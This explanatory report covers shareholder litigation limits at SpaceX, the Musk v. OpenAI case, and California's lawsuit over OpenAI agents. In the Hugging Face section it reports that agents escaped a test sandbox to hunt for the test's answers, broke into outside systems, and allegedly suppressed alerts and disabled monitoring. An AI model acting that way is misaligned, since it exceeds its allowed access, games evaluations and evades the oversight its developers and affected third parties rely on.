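The arbitration would resemble a trial. One arbitrator hears a claim of up to $5 million, and three hear a larger one. The arbitrators must apply the Texas rules of evidence, record the hearing and give reasons for their decision. They must also apply the federal limits on securities suits, which require detailed allegations at the start and restrict access to the company's documents. A court can later correct an error of law or a clearly wrong finding of fact.

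SpaceX normally pays the arbitrators. But if investors file more than three claims over the same conduct within three years, the others must wait until the first one ends, and each investor must pay half the fees for their own case. They get this money back only if they win on every claim. If the arbitrators find a claim frivolous or brought in bad faith, SpaceX can recover its legal costs.

Secrecy also makes it harder to expose a safety problem. Both sides must file their papers under seal, as far as the law allows, when either one asks a court to confirm or overturn the arbitrators' decision.

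The investor also has to bring the claim alone, and the $2,000 loss is less than an expert witness would charge for a day's work. If a million people each lost that much, a class action could seek $2 billion, enough to justify hiring whatever experts the case needed. Only SpaceX, not its shareholders, has the right to ask for similar claims to be joined. Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer* (2026) notes that the ban on class actions appears to apply in every forum, whereas in consumer contracts such bans usually apply only in arbitration.

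### Offering claims and state-law claims

Claims that SpaceX misled investors in its offering documents fall under the Securities Act of 1933, which state courts can also enforce. These claims go to the Business Court and stay there. Because of *Cyan*, other companies wrote charters that kept such claims out of state courts, but SpaceX has used the same rule to choose a state court it prefers.

| Claim | Example | Where it goes | Main obstacle |
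|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud in market trading (Exchange Act) | Managers lied about safety tests | Arbitration, after a court rules out the Business Court | Each investor must claim alone |
| Misleading offering documents (Securities Act) | The prospectus left out a known danger | Business Court | Each investor must sue alone |
| Direct claim under Texas law | Directors denied shareholders a vote | Business Court | Each investor must sue alone |
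| Derivative claim under Texas law | Directors knowingly let the company break a safety law | Business Court | The 3% threshold |

The bylaws also protect the banks that sold the shares, so an investor cannot bring a class action over the offering against the banks instead.

All these clauses bind people as shareholders, so state prosecutors and injured people who own no shares can sue SpaceX elsewhere. An injured person who owns a few shares has more reason for caution, because the bylaws define a dispute to include any claim over what officers did in that role. SpaceX might argue that this covers personal injury.

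### What the SEC changed in September 2025

SpaceX could list with an arbitration clause because the SEC had dropped its opposition to such clauses. A company cannot sell shares to the public until its registration statement takes effect. This would happen automatically after 20 days, but companies usually postpone it and ask the SEC to approve a date that suits the market. The SEC can refuse to protect investors, and it used this power to block arbitration clauses. The private equity firm Carlyle removed such a clause in 2012, and other companies later did the same after comments from the SEC, according to Mondaq's *SEC Changes Course on Mandatory Issuer-Investor Arbitration Clauses*.

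Weil's *The SEC's New Policy Statement Regarding Effectiveness Of Registration Statements* (2025) reports that the commissioners voted 3–1 on 17 September 2025 to change their policy. Under the SEC's *Acceleration of Effectiveness of Registration Statements* (2025), a clause that sends investors' federal securities claims to arbitration no longer affects the agency's decision on whether to accelerate the effectiveness of a company's registration statement. Its staff check only whether the company has disclosed the clause adequately. The SEC applied the same reasoning to listed companies that add such a clause later.

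The SEC based its new position on the Federal Arbitration Act, a 1925 law that requires courts to enforce valid arbitration agreements. But both securities statutes contain anti-waiver sections, which void any agreement to give up the statutes' protection. In 1953 the Supreme Court held that this prevented a broker from forcing a customer into arbitration. The Court reversed its position in two cases in 1987 and 1989, holding that the anti-waiver sections protect investors' substantive rights but not their choice of a court.

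Both later cases also concerned brokers, and the SEC supervised the arbitration systems involved. In 1987 the agency told the Supreme Court that arbitration without such supervision would need a separate analysis. The SEC will not supervise the arbitrators who hear claims against SpaceX. In 2025 it acknowledged this difference in a footnote but decided it did not matter, because later rulings had strongly favoured arbitration.

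For class actions, the SEC relied on *American Express v. Italian Colors* (2013). Merchants had argued that proving an antitrust claim individually would cost more than any of them could win. The Supreme Court enforced their arbitration agreements anyway, because antitrust law does not guarantee an affordable way to bring every claim. The SEC reasoned that the securities statutes do not guarantee one either.

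The SEC did not decide whether SpaceX's clause, or any other, is enforceable. That depends partly on state contract law, and Congress never gave the SEC authority to administer the Federal Arbitration Act. The SEC also took no position on whether Delaware's Section 115 conflicts with that act, and it did not address terms that might weaken investors' substantive rights. A judge may therefore give little weight to the fact that the SEC allowed a company to list.

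### How a court challenge might go

No court had seriously tested SpaceX's clauses when Manesh discussed them with Consumer Finance Monitor after the listing. *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* (Jarvis, 2026) reported in July that lawyers expect a challenge.

Investors probably could not escape the clauses by arguing that they never signed them. Courts generally treat a company's bylaws as a contract that people accept by buying its shares, even if they have not read it. Manesh believes this also applies to people who bought SpaceX shares from other investors after the listing.

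He thinks the ban on class actions is stronger in arbitration than in the Business Court. The Arbitration Act and *Italian Colors* support it only in arbitration. An investor with an offering claim could argue that the ban violates the Securities Act's anti-waiver section, or that it is unconscionable or against public policy under state contract law. SpaceX could respond with the SEC's reasoning that Congress passed both securities statutes before federal courts allowed class actions, so individual suits must have been enough to enforce them.

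A false safety claim in SpaceX's prospectus would therefore make a better test case than the Grok example, because it would go to the Business Court without a dispute over jurisdiction first.

SpaceX's choice of the Texas Arbitration Act, which Manesh calls "a gamble", creates another uncertainty. The Texas act lets the parties agree to a full review of an arbitrator's decision, but the US Supreme Court has ruled that the Federal Arbitration Act does not. Because Exchange Act claims belong in federal court, a judge reviewing a decision might apply the federal rules, and SpaceX would then lose the right of appeal it wrote for itself.

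Federal appeals courts have split over bylaws that send all derivative suits to Delaware's Court of Chancery. Only federal courts can hear claims under the Exchange Act, so these bylaws would bar derivative claims under that law. The Seventh Circuit refused to enforce Boeing's bylaw in 2022, in a case over the company's statements about the 737 MAX. The Ninth Circuit enforced a similar bylaw at Gap the next year. SpaceX may have a stronger defense than Boeing did, because its bylaws offer arbitration to investors whom the Business Court turns away.

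In Delaware, the outcome would depend on whether the Federal Arbitration Act overrides Section 115. The act normally overrides state laws that single out arbitration agreements, which would help a company that wanted to copy SpaceX. Manesh's new counterargument is that a state is a party to the charter of every company it creates, so if Delaware has not consented to arbitration, there is no agreement for the federal act to enforce. No court has accepted this theory yet.

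### For and against the clauses

Companies reasonably complain about lawsuits that follow almost any fall in share price. Claims over an offering are especially expensive because investors do not have to prove intent, so more of these claims survive an early motion to dismiss. Insurers have generally welcomed clauses that prevent duplicate suits, according to The D&O Diary. Defenders of such clauses also argue that class actions mostly move money between shareholders, since the company pays the settlement and its current owners bear the cost.

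A second defence is that investors know what they are buying. SpaceX described its clauses over several pages of its prospectus and warned that the cost of an individual claim could exceed any possible recovery. Anyone who disliked the terms could pay less for the shares or buy something else. White & Case's *SEC Policy Statement* reports that Atkins, the SEC's chairman, also stressed disclosure and transparency when he announced the new policy.

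This defence is weaker for people who own shares through an index fund, which buys whatever is in the index. It also depends on investors being able to put a price on a right they may need only after a disaster. Anyone who bought SpaceX shares before the board adopted a clause had no chance to consider it before buying.

Public pension officials in New York and California objected to the clauses before the listing, and CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, also opposed them. A critic quoted in Fortune (2026) says that arbitration "takes years, and you don't win", and that it removes any appeal. SpaceX's final bylaws do provide for an appeal, though a federal court might not honour that provision. The objections to the 3% threshold and the loss of class actions are much stronger.

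SEC enforcement recovers far less money for investors than class actions do, though supporters of the clauses could reply that the SEC will still punish fraud. Class-action settlements returned $3.7 billion in 2024, while SEC enforcement recovered $345 million, according to *SpaceX's IPO Asks Investors to Surrender More Than They Realize*, by the law firm Labaton. Labaton makes its money from class actions, and these totals do not show how many of the suits deserved to succeed. Still, the totals suggest that a company with no class actions to fear would have less reason to be careful about what it tells investors, including about safety.

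Covington's *The SEC's Policy Statement on Mandatory Arbitration Provisions* (2025) cautions that arbitration may not always be preferable for the companies that adopt these clauses. A class settlement ends nearly every investor's claim at once, whereas a decision in one arbitration binds only the investor who brought it. If 10,000 SpaceX investors filed claims, the company could win the first and still face the other 9,999. Manesh knew of only one other listed company, Zion Oil & Gas, that had adopted an arbitration clause since the SEC changed its policy.

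### Checking Anthropic and OpenAI

Delaware law would make it hard for Anthropic or OpenAI Group to copy SpaceX's limits on shareholder suits. Section 102(f) prohibits fee-shifting, and Section 115 keeps Delaware's courts open to claims that directors breached their duties. Either company could still require shareholders to bring those claims in the Court of Chancery and to bring claims about securities offerings in federal court. An arbitration clause for securities claims would probably lead to the first major dispute over the 2025 amendment.

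On the cover of its preliminary prospectus, Anthropic described its share classes in detail but mentioned no limits on lawsuits. Companies usually put such limits further inside, under "Description of Capital Stock" or among the risk factors, so the cover is not evidence that Anthropic has none. The binding terms are in the final charter and bylaws. Useful search terms are "exclusive forum", "arbitration", "class action", "jury" and "fees". A clause that only names a court is routine, but one that bans class actions could make a small shareholder's claim not worth pursuing.

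These protections last only as long as a company stays in Delaware. SpaceX was a Delaware corporation from 2002 until it moved to Texas in 2024. Anthropic could probably leave Delaware by the same steps it would take to drop its PBC status.

Shareholders may not be able to avoid a new forum bylaw by suing before it takes effect. Tesla announced in April 2024 that it wanted to move its incorporation to Texas and require shareholders to sue there. Investors filed three derivative suits in Delaware before the move took effect. The Court of Chancery enforced the Texas forum bylaw and dismissed all three, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Chancery Rejects Race to the Courthouse* (2026). Tesla has since adopted a 3% ownership threshold for derivative suits, which could block attempts to bring those claims again in Texas.

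## Bringing a case on the public's behalf

A person who owns no shares in an AI company can seldom sue over its safety decisions, so these lawsuits usually fall to a state attorney general. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. Private individuals have less scope to sue, as Elon Musk's failed lawsuit against OpenAI illustrates.

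### Who can enforce a charity's purpose

Attorneys general do most of the policing of charities, partly because the people a charity serves are often too numerous to bring a case. If anyone could sue the OpenAI Foundation, which exists to benefit all of humanity, it might spend its money on lawyers instead of its mission. An attorney general can investigate a charity, sue its directors and recover misused assets.

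Attorneys general supervise many thousands of charities with few staff, and may hear of a problem late. Courts have therefore let some private people sue as well. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), the majority of a college's trustees wanted to turn it into a conventional medical school. The California Supreme Court allowed the outvoted trustees to challenge the change. California later wrote a list of eligible people into Section 5142 of its Corporations Code:

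- the charity itself, or one of its members
- an officer or director
- a person with a contractual or property interest in the charity's assets
- the attorney general, or someone with relator status, which is the attorney general's permission to sue in the public's name

A single director can therefore bring a case without winning a board vote. The other directors cannot end the case by removing that person, because the California Supreme Court held in *Turner v. Victoria* (2023) that a director who loses the seat during the lawsuit may continue it. At the OpenAI Foundation, the most obvious candidates would be Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, the two directors who do not vote on the Group's board. OpenAI could reply that the Foundation is a Delaware corporation and that Delaware law decides who may sue its directors.

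Donors generally lose control of money they give away, but they may be able to sue if they attached enforceable conditions to the gift. In 2005, a California appeal court let a foundation sue over $1 million it had given to fund a medical professorship at the University of California, Los Angeles, because a written agreement specified the post's requirements. Someone who sent OpenAI $100 in 2016 because they admired its mission would have a much weaker claim.

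### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years. His *First Amended Complaint* (2024) listed 26 claims, including breach of charitable trust, self-dealing, unfair competition and racketeering. Far fewer reached trial, and Musk dropped his fraud claims shortly before it began. The main claims at trial were that OpenAI, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman had breached a charitable trust by using donations for private gain and had unjustly enriched themselves. Musk also accused Microsoft of helping with the breach.

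OpenAI argued that Musk had no standing, partly because much of his money had reached the company through intermediaries. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected that argument in January 2026, reasoning that the opposite rule would make many charitable trusts harder to enforce. Her ruling let Musk try to prove that his gifts came with binding terms, which was still in doubt. In March 2025, she had refused to block OpenAI's restructuring, partly because she was unsure that the founders' emails had created a trust.

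The jury did not have to settle that question because it found, on 18 May 2026, that Musk had waited too long to sue. The time limit for the trust claim was three years, and he had filed the federal case in August 2024, so he would lose if he knew, or should have known, the basis for the claim before August 2021. OpenAI had set up its for-profit subsidiary and taken Microsoft's first investment in 2019, while Musk was following the company closely. The jury's role was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal, but to revive the case he would first have to overcome the finding on timing.

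The result therefore left open whether OpenAI had promised its donors to remain a nonprofit, whether it had betrayed its mission, and whether the 2025 restructuring was lawful. It also does not bind the state, which was not a party. California law gives the state's attorney general ten years to sue over charitable assets, so Bonta may still be able to bring a claim that came too late for Musk.

Some of OpenAI's critics wanted Bonta to use that power while the trial was still going on. In Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations asked him to revisit his 2025 agreement with OpenAI in light of the evidence. Bonta has not publicly reopened the agreement, but his lawyers did use some of that evidence. *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the state's complaint quotes a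 2017 internal message, revealed through Musk's lawsuit, which suggested OpenAI should "just flip to a for-profit". A private case can help the public by producing documents, even if the plaintiff loses.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can find and exploit flaws in software. It had reduced the usual safeguards on the main model involved. According to Hugging Face's reconstruction from its own logs, summarised in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, an agent got out of the test environment to an outside computer and used that as a base to enter Hugging Face's systems. The investigators believe the agent had guessed that Hugging Face might store the test's answers and went looking for them instead of solving the problem it had been set.

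Two flaws in Hugging Face's software for processing datasets helped the attacker. One exposed passwords and other secrets, and the other let the attacker run its own code. The logs record about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, including roughly two and a half days of activity inside the company's systems. Hugging Face found that the agents had reached only five customer datasets, all with names or files that suggested a link to cybersecurity tests.

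California alleges that about 1,200 agents used a shared message board and that roughly 700 of them joined the attack, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). OpenAI accepts that its models carried out the attack. The dispute is over whether the company should have prevented it.

### The facts California alleges

California Attorney General Bonta argues that the attack was a failure of management. His complaint alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively and deceptively, removed their protections to test them, and then placed them in an environment they could escape. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had already got out and were misusing other people's systems. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

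The state also alleges that in May and June 2026, OpenAI's agents uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, a public software library, and made about 17,000 edits to a website called DseWiki. It says RubyGems stopped accepting new users for several days in May and its administrators removed more than 500 packages. The state further alleges that agents obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, and that they broke into OpenAI's own research infrastructure and gained administrator access to critical systems.

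An episode on 20 September may be more damaging to OpenAI, because it came after the company had strengthened its security. An agent escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected the escape within minutes, but the run did not stop automatically and continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in.

The most often quoted number in the complaint comes from OpenAI, which told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. Bonta's press release called the losses of control "at least 80 cyber incidents", but as Rijo points out, only some of them involved attacks on outsiders.

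California sued the Foundation as well as the Group because of the Foundation's power over the Group's directors and safety practices, but the complaint does not distinguish between the two organisations' actions. If the case reaches trial, the Foundation could argue that its committee never learned of the danger. That argument might help it in court but also confirm critics' doubts about its oversight.

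The state makes its allegations "on information and belief", the usual wording for facts that a plaintiff does not know firsthand. No court has tested the allegations.

### Proving a public nuisance

Under California law, a public nuisance harms people's health or interferes with their use of property, and affects a community or a considerable number of people. The interference must be substantial and unreasonable. A judge decides whether it is unreasonable largely by weighing the harm against the social value of the conduct.

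Nuisance law began with problems such as smoke and blocked roads, but California courts have extended it. In 2017 an appeal court upheld a finding that three companies had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for use in homes when they knew it was dangerous. The companies later settled for $305 million. Courts in other states have been more cautious. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, holding that nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product. OpenAI would have difficulty relying on that decision, since it was running the agents itself rather than just selling them.

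OpenAI's argument about the number of people affected is stronger. The agents reached five datasets at Hugging Face, and most internet users noticed nothing. California replies that any connected computer could be the next target. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the complaint mentions possible attacks on power grids, hospitals and banks. A judge may accept a serious risk as a nuisance, but would probably want evidence that such attacks are likely. The state could also cite the wider disruption that has already happened at RubyGems, if it can prove that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

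OpenAI can also argue that it has already dealt with the problem. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. The September escape weakens this defence, as does an October report in which, according to the state, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

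The hardest question for the judge may be how valuable the tests were. Before releasing a model, developers need to know whether it can carry out cyberattacks, and they can't test this if its safeguards make it refuse to try. Bonta can accept this and still argue that OpenAI could have learned the same things in a properly isolated environment, so the extra danger had little value to anyone.

California law also bars a developer from defending itself by claiming that its AI caused the harm autonomously, according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026). OpenAI could still argue that it could not have foreseen the attack, or that the flaws in Hugging Face's software were partly to blame.

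### Proving unfair competition

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, including those that don't affect competition between businesses. The state can win by proving that a practice is any one of the three.

| Type of practice | California's argument | What OpenAI could dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful | OpenAI's agents entered other people's systems without permission, and its testing was a public nuisance | Laws against hacking often require a person to have acted knowingly, and nobody at OpenAI chose the targets |
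| Unfair | The danger to internet users outweighed the value of unsafe testing | Testing dangerous models protects the public, and every major laboratory does it |
| Fraudulent | OpenAI promised strict controls and constant oversight that it did not provide | The statements were too general to mislead anyone, or were true when OpenAI made them |

The fraud argument looks the strongest because it depends least on new legal ideas. A public prosecutor only has to show that a statement was likely to deceive people, not that anyone relied on it or lost money. The state can compare OpenAI's descriptions of its testing with its internal records, much as investors did when they sued SolarWinds over its cybersecurity claims. KPBS reports that OpenAI has admitted it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

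OpenAI's reply that the state has singled it out has some basis, since Anthropic and Meta have also reported that their systems broke into places they should not have. This may help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, but it is a weak answer to the fraud claim, because other companies' accidents do not make OpenAI's statements about its own testing true.

### The dispute over subpoenas

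Bonta announced a formal investigation in September 2026 and served an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information, around the end of that month. He alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. According to the complaint, the company refused to describe every incident it knew about. The state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

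OpenAI maintains that it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. But Alabama officials had a similar complaint, saying in September that the company had not handed over everything they had asked for (Knowles, 2026, *Katherine Robertson*).

The alleged obstruction supports California's request for a court order, because a company that hides incidents is harder to trust with fixing them. The lawsuit doesn't make obstruction a separate claim. California could have asked a judge only to enforce the subpoenas. By suing, it also gains the right to demand documents and question witnesses under oath, with a judge to settle disputes over what OpenAI must produce. Unlike a shareholder making a records demand, the state can ask for any relevant staff emails.

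### Penalties and court orders

The state wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. The total depends on how the judge counts violations. If the judge counted each of 80 losses of control as a violation, the Foundation and the Group would together owe $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. Counting each of the 17,600 recorded actions against Hugging Face instead would raise the total to $88 million.

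Counting each misleading statement as a violation could produce far larger penalties. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted individual misleading communications. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users. If a judge found that OpenAI had misled one million Californians and treated each as a separate violation, the penalty could reach $2.5 billion for each defendant. Judges have wide discretion over the count and the amount, so they are unlikely to apply such a formula mechanically.

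California also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained through unfair practices and to give up any profits from them. Those profits will be hard to calculate because OpenAI did not sell the test that led to the attack. The state would have to show which later profits came from testing cheaply or quickly.

For public safety, the injunction matters more than the money. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the state's suit would force OpenAI to use monitoring systems and secure test environments. A judge could order an automatic shutdown when an agent escapes, or require OpenAI to report each loss of control to the state. The order would have to be specific enough for the company to know when it was in breach, so an instruction to "test safely" would probably be too vague.

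California could get an order before trial more easily than a private plaintiff could. When a law expressly authorises the government to seek an injunction and the government shows it will probably win, California courts presume that the danger to the public outweighs the burden on the defendant. OpenAI could rebut the presumption by showing that an order would cause it grave harm.

### Using general law instead of the 2025 agreement

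Bonta could have accused OpenAI of breaking its 2025 memorandum with him. But to prove a breach of the memorandum's safety terms, the state would need to know what the directors and the safety committee had discussed, and Bonta says OpenAI has withheld much of what he asked for. Under general law, he can build his case on what the agents did and what OpenAI told the public, and he can ask for penalties that the legislature has already set. Suing under general law doesn't prevent him from bringing a claim under the memorandum later.

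SB 53, the state's law on advanced AI, was also a poor fit. It covers some models that deceive their developers, but it requires developers to report a loss of control over a model only if this causes death or physical injury, and the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody.

General law also has the advantage of applying to every company. A ruling on what counts as careless testing would also matter to Anthropic, Google and Meta, none of which signed OpenAI's agreement. Bonta had prepared for this approach in an interview for The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025), where he said that consumer protection, antitrust and criminal laws all applied to AI. In the same interview he said his office was interested in the outcome and left it to OpenAI to decide how to make ChatGPT safer, but a year later he was asking a court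 to supervise the company's methods.

The disadvantage is uncertainty, because nuisance and consumer protection law set no standard for containing an AI agent. The judge would have to develop one from expert evidence. OpenAI may argue that the legislature should set the standard instead, and that a company could not have known in July 2026 what the law required.

### Other public and private suits

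California was the first state to sue specifically over the cyberattacks, according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. Most of the earlier state cases concern what ChatGPT tells its users.

| Plaintiff | Filed in 2026 | Main complaint | Order sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | June | ChatGPT harms children and has given information to school shooters | An end to deceptive practices and, since September, no new models without outside oversight |
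| Eight states, in separate courts | October | ChatGPT has coached users to harm themselves or others | No self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that they follow human values |
| Four nonprofits, against five companies | 12 November | Developers are building systems they cannot control | No models more capable than each company's current best |
| California | 16 November | OpenAI tested dangerous models carelessly and misled the public about it | Safe testing and monitoring |

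The Florida Department of Legal Affairs relies on the same two kinds of law as California, deceptive practices and public nuisance, but it has also sued Altman personally. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reported that the department's request for outside oversight was still pending in mid-November. If the judge grants the request, a court would control a company's training decisions, which no shareholder suit has come close to achieving. OpenAI answered that it had already paused training its most capable models and wanted rules for the whole industry, "not just one company".

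Investigations cover more than the lawsuits do. In June, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI on subjects from advertising and health data to the treatment of minors (Lyn, 2026, *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*). After the Hugging Face attack, another coalition demanded answers about it (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, is also examining the industry. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the inquiry included OpenAI and Anthropic. The FTC can sue over unfair or deceptive practices, but an inquiry often ends without a case.

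The four nonprofits are trying to do a prosecutor's job by suing on the public's behalf. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have been able to use California's Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property. The groups claim that they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the harm AI companies cause, according to National Herald's *AI safety groups sue 5 tech giants, seek halt to development*. This argument has some support in a 2023 California Supreme Court decision, which let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna because the association's staff had spent time responding to one of the company's policies. Money spent preparing the lawsuit does not count, so the nonprofits will need records of what else they did in response to the harm.

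Even if the plaintiffs have standing, a judge who would order OpenAI to fix its test environment might still refuse to freeze research at five companies, especially if the evidence concerns a future catastrophe. When a resident of Hawaii asked a federal court to keep ChatGPT out of the state until OpenAI proved it safe, the company argued that regulating AI was a "political question" for Congress and the president, not the courts. The plaintiff described this response in Today Headline's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*.

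Hugging Face could sue more easily than any of these private plaintiffs, because it suffered a loss that most people did not. But it could settle for compensation without requiring OpenAI to change how it tests its models.

### Federal attempts to override the states

Federal law can override state law (preemption), and the Trump administration has tried to limit what states do about AI. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Supporters failed to add a similar measure to a defence bill later that year. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. California Attorney General Bonta counts three federal attempts to prevent state regulation and says he opposed them all (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta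 Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. The Justice Department would have to persuade a court that the law conflicted with the Constitution or with an existing federal statute. That would be difficult to argue in California's case against OpenAI, which relies on laws that apply to every business. The state's definition of a public nuisance dates from 1872. The agreement on responsible AI that major developers signed at the White House is nonbinding, so it does not protect them from state law either.

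Congress could still end the case. In 2005 it passed a law that protected gun makers from many lawsuits and required courts to dismiss those already under way. A similar law for AI would have to cover general consumer and nuisance claims, because one that overrode only state AI regulations would probably not affect California's suit. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by mid-November 2026. The Democrats, who won control of Congress that month, want more regulation, but even a strict federal law might replace state enforcement as part of a compromise.

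### Sending evidence to an attorney general

Anyone can send information to an attorney general without a lawyer. Bonta's office has asked people who know about the Hugging Face attack or similar incidents to use its online reporting form. It also accepts letters through its Public Inquiry Unit in Sacramento. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, which urged both states to reject a plan to restructure OpenAI, is a useful model for a letter about a charity's purpose.

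A report about a safety decision should give investigators something they can check:

- the company, the system involved and the dates
- original evidence, such as server logs, messages or saved copies of web pages
- any public statement that the evidence contradicts
- the people affected, and what the incident cost them
- the names of others who could confirm the account

Suppose someone who runs a small website notices thousands of strange edits over one weekend. With logs showing where the edits came from and a bill for the repairs, the office might be able to connect the incident to others and support a claim that the company harmed a considerable number of people. A letter arguing that AI is moving too fast would add little to what the office already knows.

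The office may file the report, ask for more details, question or negotiate with the company, issue a subpoena, or share the information with other states. In April 2025, more than 50 organisations petitioned Bonta to halt OpenAI's restructuring, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI's for-profit transition* (2025). OpenAI changed its plan the next month, but both attorneys general were already reviewing the matter, so the petition was only one source of pressure.

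Investigations are usually confidential, so the sender may hear nothing for months. An attorney general represents the public, not the sender. Someone with a personal claim should consult their own lawyer, because the time limit for suing keeps running during the investigation.

An attorney general can decline to act for many reasons, such as thin evidence, harm that falls outside the state, a settlement the office has already negotiated and prefers to keep, or distrust of the person asking. Bonta's office declined to join Musk's lawsuit in 2025 because it did not see how the case served the public interest, and Musk owned a competing AI company.

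Politics and money can also affect whether an attorney general sues. California attracted $366 billion in AI-linked venture capital in 2026, half of it tied to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the boom helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. Bonta still sued OpenAI, but a future attorney general might be more reluctant.

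Courts will almost never order an attorney general to bring a case. If the attorney general doesn't act on a report, the person who made it can send the same evidence to a local prosecutor, because California also lets district attorneys and some city attorneys sue over public nuisances and unfair business practices. For OpenAI and Anthropic, those officials include San Francisco's district attorney and city attorney.

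## Raising a safety concern as an employee

Employees often see a safety problem before shareholders or attorneys general hear of it. Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no safeguards.

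An employee with a safety concern can take it to someone inside the company, a public official or the press. US law protects some reports to managers and officials, but it almost never protects a private-sector employee who gives a journalist confidential information.

### Inside the company

Most US employees work at will, which means their employer can dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code forbids dismissing someone for reporting suspected lawbreaking to a manager, or to a colleague with authority to investigate it. This protection applies even if the employee turns out to be wrong, as long as they had reasonable grounds for the suspicion. The section does not cover warnings about dangers that involve no lawbreaking.

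Such a warning can still support a claim for wrongful dismissal if it upheld an important public policy found in a statute or regulation. In *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998), an inspector said he had lost his job for objecting to shipments of aircraft parts that had failed inspection. The California Supreme Court let him sue because federal regulations on aircraft safety expressed such a policy. An AI engineer would have far fewer safety regulations to cite.

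OpenAI (2026) adopted a policy on 12 January that covers any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society. Staff can go to the Compliance team or use an anonymous line, which lets Compliance reply without learning who they are. Compliance can then pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release.

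OpenAI handles safety concerns less formally than reports of misconduct. Someone who reports misconduct should get an acknowledgement within two business days and usually an update within 30 days. A safety concern does not start a formal investigation. Compliance staff check whether the right people made the disputed decision with enough information, and may conclude that they did. Disagreement alone will probably change nothing, so an employee has a better chance by explaining what the decision-makers do not know.

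Other companies have been slower to publish their policies. In the survey behind Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI and Anthropic said they had policies but kept them private, and the Chinese developer Z.ai declined to answer. Anthropic has since disclosed more, and OpenAI's January update came after that, according to Drew's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which had sent OpenAI detailed comments on the earlier version, called the new policy the most comprehensive among leading developers.

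The common weakness of these policies is that a company can rewrite its promises and a court may not treat them as a contract. A person with a safety concern usually acts alone, though employees have more power together, as OpenAI's 2023 staff revolt showed. Anthropic's employees also have votes on a few matters.

### Public officials and the press

OpenAI's policy lets staff report to any public authority, including Congress, without telling the company first. Legal protection depends on which authority they tell and what they report. Section 1102.5 covers reports of suspected lawbreaking to government agencies, so it protects an employee who tells California's attorney general that a company has misled consumers about its testing.

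The SEC is the right authority if a company may have misled its investors. It pays informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. Someone who loses a job for reporting to the SEC can claim double back pay. The US Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018) that this remedy is not available to people who complained only to their managers.

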